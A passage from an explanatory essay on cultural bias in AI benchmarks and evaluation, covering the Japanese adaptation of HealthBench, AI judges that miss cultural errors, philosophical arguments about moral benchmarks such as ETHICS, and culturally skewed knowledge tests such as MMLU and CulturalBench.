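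Dey and colleagues show that some good local answers lose points for cultural reasons, but they published no average score and no count of these answers. They also worked with the charity that built the chatbot, so independent reviewers might have judged some of its answers more harshly.

A larger study in Japan, *Filling the clinical gaps in the benchmark* (Hisada, Endo and colleagues, 2025), had an AI model assess whether HealthBench suited Japanese medicine. The model judged 82.1% of the conversations usable as they stood, but only 39.1% of the criteria. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) had physicians adapt 79 conversations and their 1,022 criteria to Japan, and compared the adapted version with a plain machine translation.

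One user in the translated set describes sudden chest pain. The original conversation was Brazilian, so the translated criterion gave points only for Brazilian emergency numbers. None of 54 answers from 18 models met it. After the physicians replaced the numbers with Japan's 119, 48 of the same 54 answers met the criterion. One answer's total score for the conversation rose from 0.51 to 0.84, although its text was unchanged.

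For conversations that were the same in both versions, the grader's verdict changed on 17.7% of the reworded criteria and 7.3% of the unchanged criteria, so some of the changes are noise from the grader. Some of the rewording also corrected mistakes in HealthBench that had nothing to do with Japan.

The ranking of the models hardly changed. Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.817, so about 91% of pairs of models were in the same order. The top two and the bottom three kept their places, so a developer would have picked the same best model with either set of criteria.

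That is evidence against a strong selection effect when models differ widely in ability. The ranking could still change when models are closer. Qwen3-32B scored higher than Qwen3-Swallow-8B-SFT, a smaller model with extra training on Japanese text, on the translated criteria (0.421 to 0.386), but lower on the Japanese ones (0.413 to 0.425). With only 79 conversations, such small gaps could be due to chance. Using the translated criteria to train a model is a bigger risk, because the model would be rewarded for giving Japanese patients a Brazilian telephone number.

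### Errors that AI judges miss

Even a rubric suited to the right country needs a grader that can recognise a cultural mistake. *JuICE* (2026) tests whether AI models can do this. Its makers collected 1,050 AI-written stories, ideas and pieces of advice for users in the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh, in English and in each country's main language. Two native speakers and two AI models marked the faulty passages in every text. A passage stayed in the dataset only if every native speaker who checked it agreed it was wrong. The 44 native speakers approved 7,470 passages.

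Many of the mistakes were details that didn't fit the local culture, rather than false statements. A story set in Bangladesh put a character in a coffee shop instead of the roadside tea stall local readers would expect. One set in Indonesia used jasmine as a pleasant city smell, though Indonesians associate it with funerals and ceremonies.

The researchers then asked ten AI models, all released by spring 2026, to find the errors. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had an F1 score of 0.51. It found 55% of the approved passages, and 46% of the passages it marked were on the list. No model found more than 48% of the errors that people, rather than the two AI annotators, had first found. The six best models found between 38% and 69% of factual errors about a culture, but only 19% to 31% of the places where a text left out essential cultural context.

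A story can therefore contain a mistake that local readers notice immediately and lose no points for it. Developers who use such a judge to choose between models have little reason to correct the mistake. One judge found more subtle errors when given definitions and examples of them, but it also raised more false alarms, and its F1 score rose only from 0.43 to 0.44.

The dataset also shows how accuracy rewards the common answer. In a second task, the models decided whether single sentences contained an error, and most of the sentences did not. Claude Opus 4.7 judged 85% of the sentences correctly but found only 24% of the faulty ones.

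Some of the judges' apparent false alarms may have been real errors, because an error counted only if native speakers agreed on it. *JuICE* recruited mainly through universities, so older or less educated readers might have marked different passages. Its approved errors are therefore also a reference labelling that leaves out dissent, although they required stricter agreement than a majority vote.

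### Benchmarks or training text?

None of this proves that benchmarks cause AI models to favour dominant views, because either stage of training could do so before anyone runs a benchmark. A language model first learns from an enormous amount of text, much of it in English (pretraining). Developers then adjust its behaviour with further examples and with people's preferences between answers (post-training).

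There is good evidence that AI models' advice leans individualist. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, asked three models for advice on ten personal dilemmas, such as an arranged marriage, on behalf of users in ten countries. Two other AI models rated 840 answers from 1 (collectivist) to 5 (individualist). On average, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than answers to the World Values Survey from the same countries. The gap was 1.85 points for Nigeria, but for Japan the advice was 0.43 points more collectivist than the survey. These figures are rough because advice and survey answers are hard to compare on one scale. Jeripity Venkata attributes the lean to how the models were trained, but comparing only finished models can't show which stage was responsible.

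Researchers disagree about what causes the Western lean in language models. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) points to post-training as decisive, rather than pretraining text alone. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) also questions the usual explanation that the lean comes from training text. It found that AceGPT-7B, a model post-trained on Arabic text, did not move towards Arab values, and that models from American, European and Chinese developers all leaned Western. It suggests that the measuring instrument, a set of ten survey questions in English, may be responsible. *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025) reports that attempts in Sweden and Japan to pretrain models for one culture had limited results.

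These findings don't rule out training text as a cause. There might be too little Arabic post-training to outweigh what a model learned earlier. A lean shared by models from developers on three continents could come from the English text or benchmarks those developers all use, or from the survey.

The most careful experiment concerns *reward models*, which score possible answers during post-training so that another model learns to give the kind people prefer. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared ten reward models built on either Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. For the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", a reward model built on Gemma scored versions of "Love" highest, while one built on Llama scored "Freedom" highest, although the same developer had trained both on the same human preferences. The researchers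 found a similar difference in the original pretrained models. It also appeared when they trained their own reward models on identical data, and large amounts of preference data did not easily remove it.

This shows that pretraining can have a lasting effect on a model's values, but not that it explains the Western lean, since Christian and colleagues compared two model families rather than cultural groups. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that preference data also affects which texts a reward model favours, independently of its base model.

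Majority labels could also affect training. If developers train one reward model on the pooled preferences of groups A and B, it will tend to rank the more popular answer higher, for the same reason that accuracy favours the more common label. This effect would come from the training data, even if nobody published a benchmark score.

Researchers could isolate the effect of benchmarks by training many versions of one model on the same data, varying only the random starting conditions. They would then pick one version by its score on the pooled labels, one by its score on group B's labels, and one at random, and test all three on new posts labelled by group B. If the version picked by pooled labels matched group B no worse than the random one, selection by pooled labels would not explain poor agreement with group B. Repeating the experiment many times would show whether any difference was more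 than luck.

None of these studies ran such an experiment. The arithmetic shows that choosing between otherwise equally good versions by their score on majority labels will favour the majority's view. It is unknown how much of the lean in today's models comes from that selection.

### When people want the majority's answer

In some situations, rewarding the common view is reasonable. Gordon and colleagues note that a website has to either remove a comment or leave it up. When 59% of people call a post fine and 41% call it offensive, leaving it up goes against fewer people's opinions. A comedian who wants a joke that most of the audience will enjoy is also asking for a majority view, as is a traveller who wants to know how people in a country usually greet each other. Few people disagree with the majority about what objects are in a photograph or what a word means.

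This defence works only if the majority view in the benchmark is also the majority view among the website's users. If the users are 30% group A and 70% group B, only 31% of them will call the post fine. Most users then disagree with the benchmark's label, so the company can't defend the label as the popular view.

Counting people also treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad. Suppose that leaving the post up does one unit of harm to each person who finds it offensive, and removing it does c units to each of the others. Per 100 people, leaving it up does 41 units of harm and removing it does 59c. Removal does less harm if c is below about 0.7, so a website might reasonably remove a post that most of its users call fine. Gordon and colleagues suggest weighting errors this way as a future improvement to their score.

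A company can choose the majority's answer to keep more users satisfied, but winning the vote doesn't make group A right about what is offensive.

The defence is weakest when a model advises one person, because the model can give different people different answers. The mother in Mumbai who asks about breastfeeding in public isn't helped by an answer that suits most of a benchmark's physicians, and the model can tell her about Indian law without giving a mother in Ohio a worse answer.

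## Whether one labelling can be correct for every culture

A label for the boiling point of water is correct only if it fits the facts, regardless of how many annotators chose it. Philosophers disagree about whether there are any facts that could make it correct to label an act as morally wrong. This disagreement matters most for benchmarks of moral judgement, because their makers have to mark one answer to each moral question as correct.

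### How ETHICS got its labels

*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced ETHICS, one of the most cited of these benchmarks, with more than 130,000 examples. Three of its five parts are named after theories in moral philosophy: deontology (duties and rules), utilitarianism (well-being) and virtue ethics (character). The other two cover justice and commonsense morality. In the commonsense part, a model reads a first-person account and predicts whether the narrator clearly should not have acted that way.

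English speakers from the United States, Canada and Britain supplied the data. Workers on Mechanical Turk wrote most of the scenarios, and other workers relabelled them. An example about justice, deontology or commonsense morality stayed in the dataset only if at least four of five workers agreed on its label. For virtue ethics, all three workers had to agree.

For utilitarianism, workers ranked scenarios by how pleasant they would be for the person in them, "from the usual perspective of a typical person from the US". The researchers kept a set of scenarios if most of seven workers agreed with every comparison. In one pair, the narrator's mother insists on text messages during a first date, and this ranks above a date where she insists on coming along. A family that expects a chaperone might rank the two in the opposite order, but the label could still be correct about typical Americans.

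The longer commonsense examples came from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and others vote on whether they were in the wrong. Hendrycks and colleagues kept posts with at least 100 votes and 95% agreement. They removed highly political or sexual posts, and avoided asking workers about divisive subjects such as mercy killing. They also collected about 1,000 posts that split voters roughly evenly, but used them only to test whether models could recognise controversy.

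The researchers had ten workers in India judge each short commonsense example in the test set. The Indian majority matched the existing label 93.9% of the time, and the researchers suspect that idioms and misunderstandings caused many of the mismatches. This is good evidence that people in both places agree about easy cases. But Western workers had written these examples and mostly agreed about them, so the figure doesn't show how often Indians would agree about the discarded examples, or about situations only an Indian writer would think of.

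### An argument that moral benchmarks are impossible

LaCroix and Luccioni (2022), in *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics*, argue that nobody can build a benchmark that measures whether an AI system is ethical. They circulated a draft in 2022 and published the final version in 2025. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A benchmark compares a model's answers with a ground truth.
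2. A benchmark of ethics therefore presupposes that there are moral facts and that its makers can know them.
3. Philosophers dispute whether moral facts exist, so the makers can't take them for granted. If there are none, the benchmark has no ground truth.
4. Even if there are moral facts, an AI system will eventually meet rare situations that no dataset covers, and a mistake in one of them could do serious harm.
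5. So benchmarking ethics is impossible whether or not moral facts exist.

The dispute in the third step belongs to metaethics, the study of what moral claims are. *Moral realists* believe some acts are wrong regardless of what any person or society thinks. *Error theorists* agree that moral claims are attempts to state facts, but believe the claims are all false because there are no such facts. *Non-cognitivists* believe moral claims are neither true nor false, so saying "cruelty is wrong" is more like booing cruelty than describing it.

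LaCroix and Luccioni don't take a side on moral realism, but they object that makers of moral benchmarks assume it without defending it. LaCroix (2022), in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, gives the example of the Moral Machine Experiment, an online game that collected nearly 40 million answers about whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash. One of its creators said its purpose was purely descriptive. But a month after publishing the results, three of the creators proposed using such answers to automate ethical decisions. In LaCroix's view, this treats survey data as a stand-in for moral facts.

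LaCroix adds that moral dilemmas have no right answer by design, because philosophers use them to find out why people's intuitions differ. This is a fair objection to the Moral Machine, but it doesn't apply to ETHICS, whose makers deliberately left dilemmas out of the scored examples.

One could reply that a ground truth doesn't need to describe anything real. A model can learn to tell unicorns from zebras because pictures of unicorns exist and people agree about what a unicorn looks like. LaCroix and Luccioni answer that a moral benchmark built this way would measure agreement with social conventions, which vary from place to place. They accept that it may be possible to benchmark conventions, but object when researchers call the result a measure of ethics.

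### Where the argument falls short

Moral disagreement doesn't show that there is no moral truth. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism*, people who believe in objective moral truth usually attribute disagreement to a factual or logical mistake by at least one side, often because of prejudice or self-interest. Their opponents reply that some societies start from such different moral outlooks that neither side has to be mistaken. Both explanations are possible, so finding disagreement in a survey isn't enough to tell which is correct.

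LaCroix and Luccioni could accept all of this, because they say only that realism is disputed. But then their third step shows only that nobody is entitled to assume that a benchmark measures ethics, not that no benchmark could. To show that measuring ethics with a benchmark is "impossible", they also have to rule it out if realism is true, and for that they rely entirely on rare cases.

Every benchmark leaves out some rare cases. LaCroix and Luccioni point out that a chess program in an unfamiliar position can lose only a game, while a mistake with moral weight can harm people. That is a good reason not to rely on a system's score in familiar situations when deciding whether to trust it in unfamiliar ones. But a test of medical diagnosis also leaves out some rare diseases, and missing one can kill a patient, yet few people would conclude that a doctor's or a machine's skill at diagnosis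 can't be measured at all.

The argument works better against the claims people make about a score. Researchers can measure how well a model follows a company's content policy, or predicts what a typical American would say, without claiming that either is the moral truth. LaCroix and Luccioni similarly recommend that researchers talk about "values" instead of "ethics", because researchers then have to say which values they mean and whose. Naming the values makes claims about a benchmark more honest, though a company can state its values clearly and still have bad ones.

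LaCroix also considers the objection that there are no moral facts, so social acceptability is the best thing to measure. LaCroix grants this, but replies that researchers often present facts about people's opinions as facts about right and wrong. ETHICS is open to that criticism. Its labels are a reasonable record of what English-speaking annotators in three countries thought about uncontroversial cases, but the paper's title refers to "shared human values".

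### Whether a majority would find the truth

Even if there are moral facts, a crowd's labels may not match them, so a benchmark's makers still need a reason to think that their annotators know those facts.

The best-known mathematical argument for trusting a majority is the jury theorem, which the French mathematician Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. It assumes that a question has two possible answers, one of them correct, and that each voter has the same better-than-even chance of being right, independently of the others. Condorcet showed that the majority is then more likely to be right as the number of voters grows (keeping it odd to avoid ties), and that its chance of being right approaches 100%.

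Suppose that each of three voters has a 70% chance of being right. The majority is right if all three are, or if exactly two are:

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784

Three voters together are therefore right 78% of the time, and 25 voters about 98% of the time.

Dietrich and Spiekermann's *Jury Theorems* calls the existence of an objectively correct answer the main metaphysical assumption behind these theorems. An error theorist therefore can't use them to defend moral labels. A realist can, but only if the voters' errors are independent, which is unlikely among people who grew up in the same culture. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains that even voters who never speak to each other tend to make the same mistakes if they share a language, concepts or evidence. The Reddit voters whose verdicts went into ETHICS were even less independent, because they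 voted on one another's comments.

Suppose that 25 people from a culture prejudiced against a minority share that prejudice and answer a long list of moral questions. Each person has an 80% chance of answering correctly on four fifths of the questions, but only a 30% chance on the rest, which concern the minority. On average, each person is still right 70% of the time.

| Questions | One voter is right | Majority of 25 is right |
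|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (80% of the list) | 80% | Over 99.9% |
| About the minority (20% of the list) | 30% | 2% |
| All | 70% | 80% |

Without the shared prejudice, a majority vote of 25 people with the same average ability would be right 98% of the time. With it, adding thousands of voters from the same culture would leave overall accuracy at about 80%. On the questions about the minority, the majority vote does much worse than a single voter, because voting amplifies a bias that most voters share.

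A realist has a reason to recruit annotators from several cultures. If the annotators' prejudices differ, some of their errors will cancel out, and the labels will be more accurate. But a prejudice that is common in many societies, such as one against women, would still bias the labels from a mixed pool.

Majority voting can also produce labels that contradict each other. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts*, a review presented at the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), give this as one reason not to treat combined judgements as ground truth. For example, three annotators might answer three related questions about a remark:

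| | Does the remark mock a faith? | Is mocking a faith always offensive? | Is the remark offensive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Annotator 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Annotator 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Although each annotator is consistent, the majority's answers contradict each other. Most annotators agree that the remark mocks a faith, and most agree that mocking a faith is always offensive. These two answers imply that the remark is offensive, but most annotators say it is not. To score 100% on these three items, a model would have to give the same contradictory answers.

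### Philosophers as annotators

If crowds are unreliable, a benchmark's makers could ask experts instead. For *Is ETHICS about ethics?* (2024), Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin, both trained as academic philosophers, relabelled 100 randomly chosen prompts from each of the three parts of ETHICS named after ethical theories. In the utilitarianism part, they disagreed with the crowd's ranking on 19% of the pairs. They judged that 17% of the utilitarianism prompts and 8% of the deontology prompts needed more context. Another 18% of the deontology prompts didn't test ethical reasoning, because someone could answer them just by knowing what is physically impossible.

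The sample had 100 pairs, so the rate of disagreement for the whole utilitarianism part could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 28%. That rate also isn't an error rate for the crowd, because the workers had to say which of two events a typical American would find more pleasant, and a philosophy degree gives nobody special knowledge of that. Close calls were also more likely to survive in this part of ETHICS, because only four of seven workers had to agree.

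The two philosophers' training is more relevant to their other criticism, which is that the prompts don't test the theories they are named after. Better labels wouldn't solve this problem. Only one kind of utilitarian, the hedonist, thinks that pleasure and pain are all that matter. In one deontology prompt, a character asks someone to walk the dog, and the model must decide whether "the dog was walked 30 minutes ago" is a reasonable excuse. Followers of any major moral theory could accept that excuse, so a correct answer isn't evidence that a model understands deontology.

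Most other moral evaluations also rely on a set of correct answers. Snoswell and colleagues reviewed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that test the moral competence of language models. Of these, 52 compared the models' judgements with reference answers, such as those of crowdworkers or experts. Only ten assessed whether a judgement was reasonable even if it differed from the reference, and 13 tested whether users could steer a model towards a different moral outlook. Nearly all the theories behind the tests were Western. Exceptions included one study based on ancient Sanskrit tales and another that drew on Chinese culture.

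Snoswell and colleagues argue that, outside extreme cases, ground truth is unattainable in moral evaluation. They follow the political philosopher John Rawls, who held that reasonable people can disagree about many moral questions even when they reason well. They would therefore test a model for the qualities that people in a diverse society expect of each other. The model should make judgements that fall within an acceptable range, give adequate reasons for them, treat similar cases alike, and make only understandable mistakes.

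By this test, a model could call the joke about a visiting mother-in-law either fine or offensive, so neither country's annotators would be automatically wrong. The model would lose marks for giving a silly reason, or for calling the same joke about a father-in-law fine after objecting to the original.

This proposal is an improvement for items on which reasonable people differ, but somebody still has to decide which answers are acceptable, and that decision is itself a labelling. Giving reasons and treating cases alike can't replace that decision, because a bigot can also give reasons and treat cases alike. The proposal helps if cultures agree more about which judgements are unacceptable than about which one is best. That is plausible, and researchers could check it by asking annotators in several countries to mark every answer they would accept.

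### If each culture were right for itself

Other researchers would give up the search for one standard. Barcomb, Licorish and colleagues (2026) describe fairness as "a cultural construct" in *How Fair is Software Fairness Testing?* and criticise tests that present Western ideas of it as universal. They want datasets made for particular countries and tests without "a single source of truth". They expect communities' standards to conflict and would treat those conflicts as part of the test.

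A stronger claim is that each culture's labels are correct for that culture. This claim rests on metaethical relativism, the view that moral judgements are true or false only relative to a moral code. "This joke is offensive" would then be true relative to country B's code and false relative to country A's, just as a way of parking can be legal in one country and illegal in another.

Relativism is appealing partly because it seems to support tolerance. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* includes the argument that relativism encourages people to understand other cultures on their own terms. Some relativists add that it is wrong to judge or interfere with societies that have a different morality, a view that David Wong (1998) calls normative relativism in *Moral relativism*.

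The British philosopher Bernard Williams argued in *Morality* (1972) that if right and wrong are always relative to a society, there can't also be a rule against interference that binds every society. Suppose country A's moral code tells its people to spread their standards abroad. A relativist would have to say that, by A's code, they are right to impose those standards on country B.

Tolerance may still be a good policy, but it needs a different justification. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one that Wong proposed in 1984: people shouldn't interfere with others unless they could justify the interference to them. Without a shared morality to appeal to, they often couldn't, so relativism does mean there are more cases in which people should leave each other alone. But the argument works only for those who accept the principle, and some societies may not.

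A company that uses country B's labels in country B because "no culture should impose its standards on another" is also applying a universal standard of its own, and should defend that standard as universal.

Williams thought that people could properly judge another way of life if it was a real option for them. He wasn't defending a universal moral code, and he thought it inappropriate to call the life of a medieval samurai just or unjust, because nobody today could adopt it. But people who use the same website and report each other's posts clearly do have each other's ways of life as real options.

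Relativists also have to say which group sets the standard. Someone's religion may forbid abortion while their country's moral code permits it, and relativism alone doesn't settle which they should follow. A society's moral code can also differ from what most of its members think. Before the Civil War, some Americans argued against slavery, and a relativist can say that they understood their society's fundamental standards better than the majority did. So even if relativism is true, a majority vote among annotators could give the wrong label for the annotators' own society.

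Deferring to a group can also silence its weaker members. In her 1997 essay *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?*, the political philosopher Susan Moller Okin saw a "real tension" between promoting women's equality and preserving disadvantaged cultural groups. According to a review in Times Higher Education, she argues that special rights for such groups strengthen their elites and keep women subordinate. The objection doesn't depend on the sweeping claim, which the review also attributes to her, that only Western societies have given men and women equal rights. It requires only that some members of a group have more say than others, as they do almost everywhere. A team that finds its annotators through community leaders may therefore record the leaders' view as the culture's.

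### An insult that the majority finds harmless

Suppose 90% of people in a country belong to one ethnic group and 10% to another. The larger group has an old nickname for the smaller one. In the larger group, 80% of people call the nickname harmless, but in the smaller group only 5% do.

Across the country, 72.5% of people therefore call it harmless, so the majority label is "fine". The label would stay the same even if everyone in the smaller group objected. Five annotators drawn at random from the country would include nobody from the smaller group 59% of the time.

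Anyone who believes that a country's majority labels are correct for everyone there must also believe that the nickname is harmless, even if the people it refers to find it offensive. They could avoid this by treating the smaller group as a separate culture with its own correct labels. But then "fine" and "offensive" are both correct labels for the same post in the same town, and the website still has to keep the post or remove it. Young people in the smaller group might also disagree with their elders, and by the same reasoning they would have their own correct labels. If the splitting continues until every person has their own correct labels, no group's labelling has any authority over its members.

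The majority could also be making an ordinary factual mistake. Whether the nickname is harmless depends partly on what happens to the people who hear it. If children miss school because of it, or if it often comes before a physical attack, it does harm, and people in the larger group may not know. Even someone who doesn't believe in moral facts can say the majority is wrong about this. Researchers could study these effects, and members of the smaller group are likely to know more about them than most annotators. Better information might change the label, though people could still disagree about how much hurt justifies removing a post.

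### Positions in between

Several philosophers believe that morality is partly universal and partly local. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Philippa Foot held that some moral judgements, such as that the Nazi attempt to exterminate the Jews was wrong, are objectively true, while others are true only by the standards of a particular society. David Wong believes there can be more than one true morality, but that each must help people cooperate and flourish. David Copp argues that all societies have the same basic needs, so the moral codes they have good reason to adopt will be similar though not identical. Martha Nussbaum starts from a single account of a good human life, based on Aristotle's, and accepts that a virtue such as generosity may take different forms in different communities.

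A benchmark could follow the same pattern, with a *floor of rights* that applies everywhere and local labels for everything above it. Demeaning ethnic nicknames could be labelled offensive in every country, whatever the local majority thinks, while swearing at a referee could be labelled offensive in B but not in A. Unlike deferring to each group, this protects the people Okin was worried about.

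The hard part is deciding what the floor should include. A team might mistake its own customs for universal rights. Rights can also conflict, as freedom of speech and protection from abuse do in the nickname example. Above the floor, it remains open which group decides and what happens to its dissenters.

Under prescriptive annotation, a label is correct if it applies the published policy correctly, so one labelling can be correct for posts from every country, just as a referee's decision can be correct under the rules of football. Realists, error theorists and relativists could all agree on the label despite disagreeing about the metaphysics of morality. They could also all agree that the policy is unfair, because applying a rule correctly doesn't justify the rule.

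A *fair procedure* addresses that problem. The people a policy affects would help write it, hear the reasons for it and be able to challenge it later. Those who lost the argument would at least have had a chance to make their case. This is close to what Wong calls accommodation, which includes learning from people one disagrees with, compromising with them and staying on good terms.

A procedure can still be unfair if some participants have much more power than others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that weaker members of a society may be prudent to accept an agreement even if it has no moral authority over them. A group with 10% of the votes could also lose every decision about the nickname, so the procedure needs limits on what the majority can decide, such as a rule that it can't vote to permit abuse of a minority.

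Combining these positions is probably the most defensible choice for a company that moderates posts in many countries. The company could protect a few basic rights everywhere, let people in each country help settle the rest, and publish the resulting policy for annotators to apply. People in country B who still objected to a label could then ask the company to change the rule behind it, without having to prove that most of the annotators were wrong about morality.

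## Cultural bias in tests of knowledge

People can dispute moral labels, but most answers in a test of general knowledge are matters of fact. If people in countries A and B agree on every answer, a model's accuracy is the same by either country's standard. The choice of questions can still favour country A.

Suppose a history exam has 100 questions, 90 about country A and 10 about country B. Let w be the share of questions about A, and let a and b be a model's accuracy on each country's history:

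score = w × a + (1 − w) × b

If an exam has 90 questions about country A and 10 about country B, a model that gets 95% of the questions about A and 50% of those about B right scores 90.5%. A model that gets 85% of both right scores 85%. With 50 questions about each country, the first model would score 72.5% and the second would still score 85%, so their order would reverse. Someone from country B who checked the original exam's answer key would find no mistakes.

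### American questions in a worldwide exam

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a widely used exam for AI models, with about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in English on 57 subjects, from algebra to American history. Developers often translate it to test models in other languages, but a Hindi translation still contains the questions on American history.

In *Global MMLU*, Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2025) examined how much of the exam depends on culture. They drew 50 questions at random from each subject, 2,850 in all, and had 200 paid and volunteer annotators tag those that required knowledge of a culture, a region or a dialect. At least three people reviewed each question, and the researchers kept a tag if at least half of those reviewers had chosen it. They classed questions with any of the three tags as *culturally sensitive* and the rest as neutral.

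By this rule, 792 questions (28%) were sensitive. The share was 68% in the humanities but only about 3% in science and mathematics. One sensitive question is about voting behaviour in the United States. Another is about the opportunity costs of a "Mom & Pop"-owned business, which could confuse an economist who doesn't know that the expression means a small family firm.

A sensitive question can still be fair. All 50 questions on world religions were sensitive, which an exam on religion could hardly avoid. The range of cultures the questions cover is stronger evidence of bias. Of the culture tags, 86.5% were for Western culture, 4.0% for South Asian, 3.1% for East Asian and 2.7% for Middle Eastern. Nearly three quarters of the questions on Western culture required knowledge of the United States. Of the region tags, 64.5% were for North America and 20.4% for Europe.

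Singh and colleagues published the exam in 42 languages with improved translations, and marked the sensitive and neutral questions so that developers can report a separate score for each group. They didn't write new questions about other cultures, so the imbalance remains.

### How far the rankings moved

Singh and colleagues then tested 14 models from 2024. In each language they ranked the models on the whole sample, on the neutral questions and on the sensitive ones. Compared with the ranking on the whole sample, the 14 models moved a combined average of 3.7 places per language on the neutral questions and 7.3 on the sensitive ones. The movement on the sensitive questions was therefore about half a place per model.

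Some of that movement probably has nothing to do with culture. The neutral questions make up 72% of the sample, so a ranking on them is bound to resemble the overall ranking more closely. The two sets also cover different subjects. Humanities questions make up 56% of the sensitive set and 10% of the neutral set, while science and mathematics questions make up 3% and 45%. A model that is better at algebra than at history will therefore drop in rank on the sensitive questions, whatever it knows about other cultures. Qwen2.5 7B, a small Chinese model, fell three places on the sensitive questions in five of the languages, including Chinese.

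Whether models averaged higher scores on sensitive or neutral questions depended on the choice of subjects. On the full sets, models did better on sensitive questions than on neutral ones (66.8% against 61.6% for large models with published weights). On a smaller version with 200 questions of each kind, drawn only from subjects that contained both, models did worse on the sensitive questions.

*Gold vs. Translation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) later found very little difference between model rankings on culturally sensitive and neutral questions. In the study, 29 models answered machine-translated MMLU questions in five languages. The two rankings had a Kendall's tau of 0.91 to 0.94, which means that about 96% of pairs of models were in the same order. The models ranged from under two billion to more than 70 billion parameters. Closely matched models could still change places,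 as in the Japanese version of HealthBench, but the evidence that cultural questions reorder the whole field is weak.

### Translated tests and locally written ones

Sorting MMLU's questions can't show how a model would do on questions that people in another country would think to ask. Thellmann and colleagues (October 2026) therefore compared translated MMLU with tests written in Estonian, Lithuanian, Swedish, Danish and Norwegian. The local tests included school exams, a citizenship test and a public broadcaster's quiz.

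They first measured how much local knowledge these tests require. Three professional annotators, all native speakers, judged each of 500 questions, 100 per language. A majority of the annotators considered 319 questions (64%) culturally sensitive, ranging from 22 of the Estonian questions to 97 of the Danish ones. All three agreed on 65% of the Norwegian questions and 91% of the Estonian ones. The annotators found it harder to name the kind of knowledge a question required, and on 23 questions all three gave different answers.

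GPT-5.2, an AI model, labelled the remaining questions. Its labels matched the annotators' majority on 90.6% of the 500 local questions but on only 73.3% of a set of MMLU questions. In the MMLU set, it missed 38% of the questions that people had marked as sensitive. Thellmann and colleagues attribute the lower agreement to cultural cues that are only implicit in the English questions. For example, a question that assumes American law without naming the country can look neutral, while an explicit reference to Danish law is easy to notice.

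The researchers then checked whether translated MMLU ranked the 29 models in the same order as each local test, and whether the same five models came top in both.

| Local test | Kendall's tau | Shared top five | Evidence that translated MMLU adds information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish university entrance and professional exams | 0.89 | 5 | Robust |
| Estonian school exams | 0.88 | 5 | Robust |
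| Lithuanian exam questions | 0.87 | 5 | Robust |
| Norwegian broadcaster's quiz | 0.85 | 4 | Robust |
| Danish citizenship tests | 0.82 | 3 | Marginal |
| Estonian exam questions from another collection | 0.72 | 3 | Marginal |
| Facts about Sweden | 0.51 | 3 | None |

The last column comes from a regression. Strong models do well on almost any test, so two tests can rank models alike even if they measure different things. The researchers therefore first predicted each model's local score from its size and its score on a reading test in the same language, and then added its translated MMLU score:

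local score = b₀ + b₁ × log(size) + b₂ × reading score + b₃ × translated MMLU score

If the last term improves the prediction, translated MMLU contains information about local performance that size and reading ability don't. The researchers called the evidence robust if the improvement remained when they resampled the models and when they left out each model family in turn.

For the Swedish exams, adding MMLU explained another 12.8% of the variation in scores. It added only 2.4% for the Estonian school exams, but size and reading had already explained 95.4%, so MMLU accounted for about half of what was left. For the facts about Sweden, the improvement was not statistically significant (p = 0.242).

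Thellmann and colleagues conclude that a translated test is most useful when it covers the same subjects as the local one. Doctors' licensing exams in Sweden and medical questions in MMLU share a lot of material, but no American exam has much on Swedish public figures. The share of sensitive questions doesn't fully explain the results, since the evidence was still robust for the Norwegian quiz, which covers Norwegian culture and current affairs. The test of Swedish facts was also the only one without multiple-choice options, so its format may partly account for the result. All five languages come from one part of Europe, and the agreement could be much lower for Yoruba or Hindi.

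Even if two benchmarks rank models in the same order, the ranking doesn't show how good the models are. A company in Stockholm that wants to know how often its chatbot is wrong about Swedish politicians needs to test it on questions about them, even if the best chatbot also scores highest on translated MMLU.

### Questions with several right answers

Some researchers have written tests about many countries from scratch. *CulturalBench*, by Chiu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), now has 1,696 English questions about 45 countries and regions. Contributors described customs from their own lives, such as Singaporeans reserving seats with a packet of tissues. An AI assistant turned each description into a question with four options, which the contributor could then revise until it was hard for another model.

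Five people checked each question. They were nationals of the country it concerned and had mostly lived there before they were 18. They could choose several options, answer that none was correct, or say that they didn't know. An option counted as correct if at least four of the five chose it. Chiu and colleagues discarded questions with no such option, which removed over 40% of the more than 3,000 they started with. Questions about Welsh customs failed at first because people in England didn't know the answers, so the researchers sent such questions to people in Wales.

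Most people would say that the utensil Chinese people usually use is chopsticks, but spoons are also common. An ordinary multiple-choice test doesn't show whether a model knows this. A harder version therefore asks the model to judge each of the four options as true or false, and gives the point only if all four judgements are right. Random guessing scores 25% on the ordinary version and 0.5⁴, or 6.25%, on the harder one.

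The best model at the time, OpenAI's o1, scored 89.6% on the ordinary version and about 61% on the harder one, while people scored 92.4% on both. On the harder version, models averaged 49.6% on questions with one correct option and 20.9% on those with several, while people's scores on the two kinds differed by only 6.1 points. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the scores are only of historical interest. Chiu and colleagues attribute the gap to a tendency to settle on the single most typical answer, which ordinary accuracy scoring rewards.

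The four-out-of-five rule creates a problem of its own. Suppose 70% of people in a country would accept "spoon". The chance that at least four of five checkers choose it is:

5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.53

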